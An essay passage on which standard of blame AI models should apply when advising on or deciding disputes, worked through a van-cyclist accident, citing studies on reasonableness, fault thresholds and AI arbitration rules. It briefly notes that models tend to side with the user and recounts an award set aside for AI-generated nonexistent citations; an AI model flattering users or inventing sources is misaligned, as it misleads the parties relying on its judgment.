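Steering needs a different measurement, since a model can respond strongly to an instruction and still get the viewpoint wrong. Suppose a model normally blames the driver in 90% of its answers, while members of a community do so in 30%. When told to answer as a member of that community, the model might blame the driver in 60% of its answers or in none. Either result reduces the error from 60 points to 30, but at 60% the model has moved too little, and at zero it has exaggerated the community's view. Researchers should therefore report the direction of the error as well as its size.

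A model's verdicts and the weights it gives to facts need separate scores. Suppose a community assigns the driver 70% of the blame after a 6-hour shift and 40% after a 14-hour one. A model that assigns 40% in both cases matches the community's verdict in the 14-hour case but gives exhaustion no weight. The score for weights should therefore compare how much the model's verdict and the community's verdict change when one fact is changed.

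The two scores are likely to differ. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, 2026) compared the reasons that people and models gave for their judgments of 500 moral cases. The models often agreed with the majority's verdict but put different emphasis on considerations such as harm, desert and whether an excuse was relevant. Similarly, *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of decisions in organisations, found that models with similar accuracy in one field could differ greatly in how closely they followed the organisation's way of deciding. The reasons that people or models state may not be what produced their verdicts, so changing the facts of a case is a stronger test than asking for an explanation.

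Finally, researchers should test whether a model's verdict changes when they swap the parties' names, genders and nationalities. A pluralistic model's verdict may change when it applies another community's standard, but it shouldn't change because the driver has a foreign name. This requirement can conflict with matching people's judgments faithfully, because raters have prejudices too. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models that played jurors with different profiles based some decisions on ideology or affinity, much as human jurors do. If a community's raters blame a foreign driver 10 points more for the same accident, a model that matches them perfectly will too. Giving raters the swapped versions as well would reveal the prejudice. The developer could then remove it from the model, although the model would match the raters less exactly.

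## Which standard should a model apply when it has to decide a dispute?

A model that gives advice can leave the choice of theory to the user, but one that decides a dispute has to apply a single theory, which the loser may reject. If the van driver thinks exhaustion excuses almost everything and the cyclist thinks it excuses nothing, no verdict can satisfy both. The loser has a reason to accept the verdict only if the case for the standard doesn't depend on who wins. One test is whether the decision-maker could have named the standard before hearing the facts. An insurer that takes a strict view of exhaustion only after learning that its customer is the cyclist fails this test.

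### Five candidates

The law, or the rules of the forum, is usually the best standard to apply when someone will enforce the decision. People can look the rules up beforehand, voters or members can change them, and a loser can appeal if the decision-maker misapplied them. But they cover only some disputes. No statute settles whether one sister owes another an apology, for example. They also often settle only who pays, so a tool that applies strict liability shouldn't call the person who pays blameworthy. And some laws are unjust, as one would be if it let courts punish a man for a murder his brother committed.

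**A standard that both parties accept** gives the loser less reason to object to the outcome. Two companies from different countries may prefer their industry's code to either country's law. But consent means little if one side had no real choice. If the delivery firm's contract holds drivers responsible for every accident, however many hours they work, a driver who signed it because they needed the job has hardly accepted that standard. The parties can also agree on a standard that is unfair to someone else. The firm and the cyclist might both be content to blame the driver's carelessness if the driver is not there to object.

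**The user's own standard** suits questions people ask about themselves. After an accident, a driver who believes that nobody should drive tired may want help working out whether they lived up to that belief. When the answer affects someone else, applying the user's standard lets one party control the verdict, and models already tend to side with the user.

**The local community's standard** matters because people rely on it when deciding how to act. At a depot where everyone expects vans to sound a horn before reversing and people on foot to keep clear when they hear it, a driver who sounded the horn has a better defence than on a street where nobody knows the signal. But a whole community can be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeal court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather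 warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. A model that only followed custom would excuse a driver for not looking if nobody at the depot looked.

**The developer's default** applies when nobody has specified a standard, and critics can test it if the developer publishes it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, mediator or civil servant who serves people with deep moral disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones, though the constitution warns against false balance. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec similarly ask models to describe the significant views fairly, but to state plainly that clear wrongs such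 as slavery are wrong.

These policies suit advice, but they can't settle the van claim. Being even-handed means treating the driver and the cyclist alike, but it doesn't determine how far exhaustion excuses anyone. A more specific default would settle that, but the people it affected would have had no say in it, and one company's view could decide a very large number of disputes.

### How courts choose between laws

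Courts face a similar problem when an accident has links to two countries, and they use choice-of-law rules to settle which country's law applies before deciding who was at fault. In most of the European Union, the Rome II Regulation applies the law of the country where the damage occurred by default. If both parties live in the same country, that country's law usually applies instead, and the parties can also agree on a law after the accident. A court can still refuse to apply a foreign rule that plainly conflicts with the basic public policy of its own country.

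The 1963 American case *Babcock v. Jackson* shows why a court might combine two places' standards. A passenger from New York was hurt when her host, also from New York, crashed his car in Ontario, where the law barred guests from suing their drivers. The New York court allowed her claim because whether a guest could recover from her host mainly concerned the place where they both lived. But it said Ontario's rules of the road would normally determine whether someone had driven carelessly there. Rome II also directs courts to take account of the safety rules in force where the event happened.

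A model could separate questions about blame in the same way. It could judge the van driver's conduct by what people expect of drivers in that street, because the driver could find this out and the cyclist relied on it. If both people belong to the same community, it could then use that community's standard to decide what they owe each other afterwards. For example, if both came from a place where relatives usually help to pay for accidents, a mediator could reasonably raise that possibility with the family. As with the public-policy exception, a model can apply another community's standard and still refuse to blame the driver's brother.

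The analogy with law fails because each country's law has official texts and courts to interpret them. Nobody has the authority to state the Korean theory of blame, and the answers of 52 people on the streets of Seoul don't establish what it is, so a model that tried to apply it would have to make up part of it.

### What counts as reasonable

Even when everyone agrees which law applies, applying it often requires deciding whether someone took reasonable care, and people who disagree about blame may disagree about that too. Lawyers distinguish a rule, such as a speed limit, from a standard, such as reasonable care, which requires a judgment about the circumstances. Earlier research by Kevin Tobia found that people's idea of a reasonable amount tends to fall between what they think is average and what they think is ideal. On that view, a reasonable driver is more careful than most drivers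 but is allowed some lapses.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, tested whether models share the public's sense of what is reasonable. They recruited 500 people online. About half said what amount would be reasonable in 25 situations, such as how long a building project may overrun, and the rest said what amount would be ideal. The researchers also asked 26 models from six companies for the reasonable amounts, 20 times each, and told the models to give a number without any reasoning.

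The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers. They differed detectably from people's on 23 questions, but the gap was very large on only four. The models' answers also varied much less. For example, the models nearly always answered 24 hours when asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. On several questions, their median answer was more favourable to the government or to companies than people's was.

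| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait before a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Ban on working for a competitor | 6 months | 12 months |

Bias is one possible explanation, but the models may also have reproduced legal rules where people gave their opinions. US immigration law, for example, generally gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, and several states require landlords to give 24 hours' notice. Relying on such rules would be a mistake for a model standing in for a jury, but useful for one applying the law of the forum. It would not explain why the models favored lower safety spending by carmakers. That result is more worrying for the van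 case, because a model that accepts companies' choices more readily than the public does may also accept a 14-hour shift too readily.

Across all 25 questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and graduates than to those of other participants. The statistical tests probably overstate the evidence for these differences, because 20 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 20 people.

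*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), which reports more than 10,000 simulated judgments, found that leading models often follow ordinary people's reasoning even where it departs from legal doctrine. For example, they treated hidden fees as more enforceable than fair. The models were better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each one matters.

### When one percentage point ends a claim

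Comparative fault reduces an injured person's compensation by their share of the fault. If the cyclist's injury cost $100,000 and the cyclist was 49% at fault, the cyclist would receive $51,000. Many American states also set a threshold, often 50% or 51%, at which the injured person gets nothing. With a 50% threshold, one more percentage point of fault would reduce the cyclist's compensation from $51,000 to zero. If a model's percentages vary by a few points each time it reads the same file, chance could decide a claim near the threshold.

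Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people change their findings of fault when they learn the financial consequences. They gave 199 Americans, acting as mock jurors, two of four stories about accidental harm involving an AI system, such as one that deleted a business's data. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that ran it and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, some participants learned about a rule with a threshold, while others learned only about rules without one. All of them then divided the fault a third time, with a calculator showing who would pay what.

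Only 10 of 258 judgments (3.9%) crossed the threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) among participants who had not learned about it. None of the four threshold rules had a clear effect by itself. Across all four rules combined, outcomes that favoured the victim became 3.9 percentage points more common (uncertainty range 0.3 to 7.6). Jurors in real cases might move their judgments across a threshold more often, because for some rules few participants had started close enough to cross it easily, and no real victim stood to lose money.

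Participants who did cross the threshold rarely mentioned the money. One reduced the victim's share from 50% to 49% without changing the explanation. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% by assuming that it had assured the user the data would be safe, which the story had not mentioned. It would be more honest to report the 50% and say that the law is unfair, though someone could defend such changes as a way to avoid an unfair law. Developers can check a claims tool for the same effect by giving it each case with and without the threshold. If its percentages change, they are not based purely on fault.

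The study also shows that the verdict depends on which parties people can blame. Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both stories, 69 gave the AI some of the fault at least once. When they could no longer blame the AI, they increased the victim's or the user's share in 71 of 97 such judgments. Some of the increase came from scaling up every remaining share to reach 100%, but in 26 of 95 judgments the victim or user gained more than scaling would explain. Similarly, if a claims form for the van accident lists only the driver and the cyclist, some of the blame for the 14-hour shift may fall on the cyclist.

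Participants also answered questions based on the Path Model, such as whether each party had an obligation to prevent the harm. Their answers were much better at predicting which party would get more of the fault than how much it would get. When two parties had caused the harm unintentionally and scored the same on obligation and capacity, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. So even people who agree on the factors that determine blame may not agree on the percentages a claims tool has to produce.

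Sometimes the law makes part of that disagreement irrelevant. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, the jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%. The court added the two shares because employers are legally responsible for what employees do at work. The total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, so the victim could collect all the compensation from the employer.

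### Why would anyone accept a model's verdict?

One objection is that a machine has no standing to blame anybody. In experiments by Ghezae and colleagues, people expected blame to be less effective when they thought the blamer lacked standing. Those blamers had usually behaved badly themselves, whereas a chatbot may lack standing because it cannot answer for its behaviour at all. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the philosopher Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms are not moral agents because they cannot recognise people's moral claims on them. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz give reasons to doubt that a chatbot can really apologise. It seems odd for something that cannot take responsibility to demand that the van driver do so.

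But deciding a dispute doesn't require that kind of standing. A judge with a record of speeding can still fine a speeding driver, because the judge's authority comes from the law rather than personal virtue. An arbitrator's authority comes from the parties' agreement. A model used in either setting could act under that authority, provided a person or institution answers for its mistakes.

People may like a model's moral reasoning without accepting its authority. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni and colleagues showed 299 American adults pairs of moral evaluations, one by a person and one by GPT-4, without revealing the sources. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on most measures, including trustworthiness, and when later asked which were GPT-4's, they did better than chance. But they were judging short texts about other people's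 conduct, and nobody's job or legal claim depended on what GPT-4 wrote. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it more than those who don't. Experience may reassure them, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to use it.

When a decision comes with reasons, the losing party can check them. In April 2026, the Superior Court of Québec set aside an arbitrator's award in a dispute over about 1.2 million Canadian dollars. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, central parts of the arbitrator's reasoning relied on nonexistent court decisions and scholarly works generated by AI. The court held that the parties were entitled to a decision by the person they had chosen, and that a decision's legitimacy depends on that person's own reasoning. The court did not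 ban the use of AI, and Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that an award may stand if AI played only a minor part in it.

A model can also give fluent reasons that hide the standard it applied. "The driver failed to take reasonable care" may rest on an unstated view that exhaustion doesn't count, even though it sounds like a finding. A useful explanation would include how much weight the model gave exhaustion and whether a six-hour shift would have changed the verdict. Disclosing that an AI was involved isn't enough, since labeling flattering advice as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive in Cheng's experiments.

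An appeal helps only if the loser can challenge the standard as well as the facts. The same model would mostly apply the same theory of blame again. Another company's model might not help much either, because the 26 models agreed closely about what is reasonable. The appeal should go to a person with the authority to reject the model's weighting.

### What arbitration services and the EU require

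The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator meets some of these conditions. In *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, the association explains that both parties check the AI's summaries of their claims before the human arbitrator decides. Its *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution* says the arbitrator also sees the parties' comments, and it cites research that people accept outcomes more readily when they feel heard. When the association launched the system, it left "cultural nuances" to a later phase of development. That matters little while the system handles construction disputes from documents alone, but Dechert reports plans to extend it to other kinds of dispute in 2026.

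The EU's AI Act treats many systems that help decide disputes as high-risk. Recital 61 includes private dispute resolution when the outcome has legal effects for the parties, and states that final decisions "must remain a human-driven activity". The duties for such systems, which include record-keeping and human oversight, were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment now in force postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

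According to Wolters Kluwer's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act*, draft guidelines from May 2026 indicate that the EU AI Act covers arbitration. The examples in the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* treat a system that drafts small-claims decisions as high-risk, but not a court's chatbot that explains deadlines and forms. Cuatrecasas notes that the draft guidelines also exclude tools that lawyers use for their clients, and that the guidelines are not binding. A European equivalent of the AI Arbitrator would therefore probably be high-risk, while a simulator that one party uses to prepare for a settlement probably would not. The Act roughly distinguishes deciding from advising. It regulates how a decision-making system operates, but does not determine how much exhaustion should excuse a driver.

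### The van case as private advice

Suppose the driver asks a chatbot, "Was it my fault?" The driver's own standard is a sensible place to start, because the driver is deciding what to think and do next. The chatbot can say that failing to look was a serious mistake on almost any view, but that views differ on how far the 14 hours reduce the blame. It can then ask whether stopping was a real option. If the driver has a settled view about tiredness, the chatbot can work through what that view implies, including for the manager.

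The model should say that it has heard only one account, and that the cyclist might describe the street or the speed differently. It should also distinguish moral blame from legal liability, and suggest that the driver get legal advice before sending a message that admits fault, since the message could affect the claim.

The chatbot should not give a percentage, because one person's account cannot support that much precision. It also should not declare the manager guilty if the driver only suspects that the manager knew about the exhaustion.

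### The van case as a company inquiry

Suppose the delivery firm now asks a model to review the accident and recommend whether to discipline the driver. The model should apply the firm's published rules as the firm applied them in earlier cases, within the limits of employment law. The driver could have known those rules, and the prompt writer's personal views are no basis for ending someone's job. If the firm gave other drivers a warning for reversing without looking, it would need a reason other than the cyclist's injury to dismiss this one, unless its rules make the outcome relevant.

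The firm wrote the rules, set the shifts and employs the manager. It may require tired drivers to stop, but cut the hours of those who do. A model that reads only the rule will blame the driver for driving on. The model should therefore also request the rota, any complaints about exhaustion and the records of what happened to drivers who stopped early.

Its report should name the rule it applied, list the evidence it lacked, and explain how it treated exhaustion. The driver should see the report and be able to respond, and someone other than the depot manager should make the decision and hear any appeal. Arthur Cox notes that the EU AI Act lists employment as a high-risk area, so a tool built for such decisions may have to meet the Act's requirements.

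If the firm tells the model to leave out the shifts, the model can still say whether the driver broke the rule about looking. It should decline to say who was to blame for the accident, and explain that this is because of the instruction. If the main question is the firm's own conduct, the model should recommend an outside investigator.

### The van case as arbitration

Finally, suppose the cyclist and the firm agree to arbitrate the claim for compensation. The law they choose, or the law the forum's rules select, should govern, rather than either party's private theory of blame or the model's default. Where that law requires a judgment about what was reasonable, the human arbitrator should make it, and the model can set out the arguments and the outcomes of similar cases.

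Much of the moral disagreement about the accident may have no effect on the award. Suppose the model's draft assigns 10% of the fault to the cyclist, 40% to the driver, 20% to the manager and 30% to the firm, and the loss is $100,000. If the firm is legally liable for its employees' faults, it owes $90,000 however the other 90% is divided among the driver, the manager and the firm. The model can therefore leave open how far exhaustion excuses the driver. It should do so because the driver is not a party to the arbitration and has had no chance to respond.

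The cyclist's 10% share of the fault deserves far more attention, because it costs the cyclist $10,000 under comparative fault but all $100,000 where any fault by the victim bars the claim. The draft should explain what the cyclist did carelessly and what a careful cyclist would have done instead. It should also disclose the governing law, the model's role and how much the percentage changed over repeated runs.

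If those runs fall on both sides of a legal threshold, the model should give no percentage and tell the arbitrator why. It should do the same if the cyclist's share depends on whom to believe, for example if the cyclist says the van's reversing lights were off and the driver says they were on. The arbitrator can then call both to a hearing.
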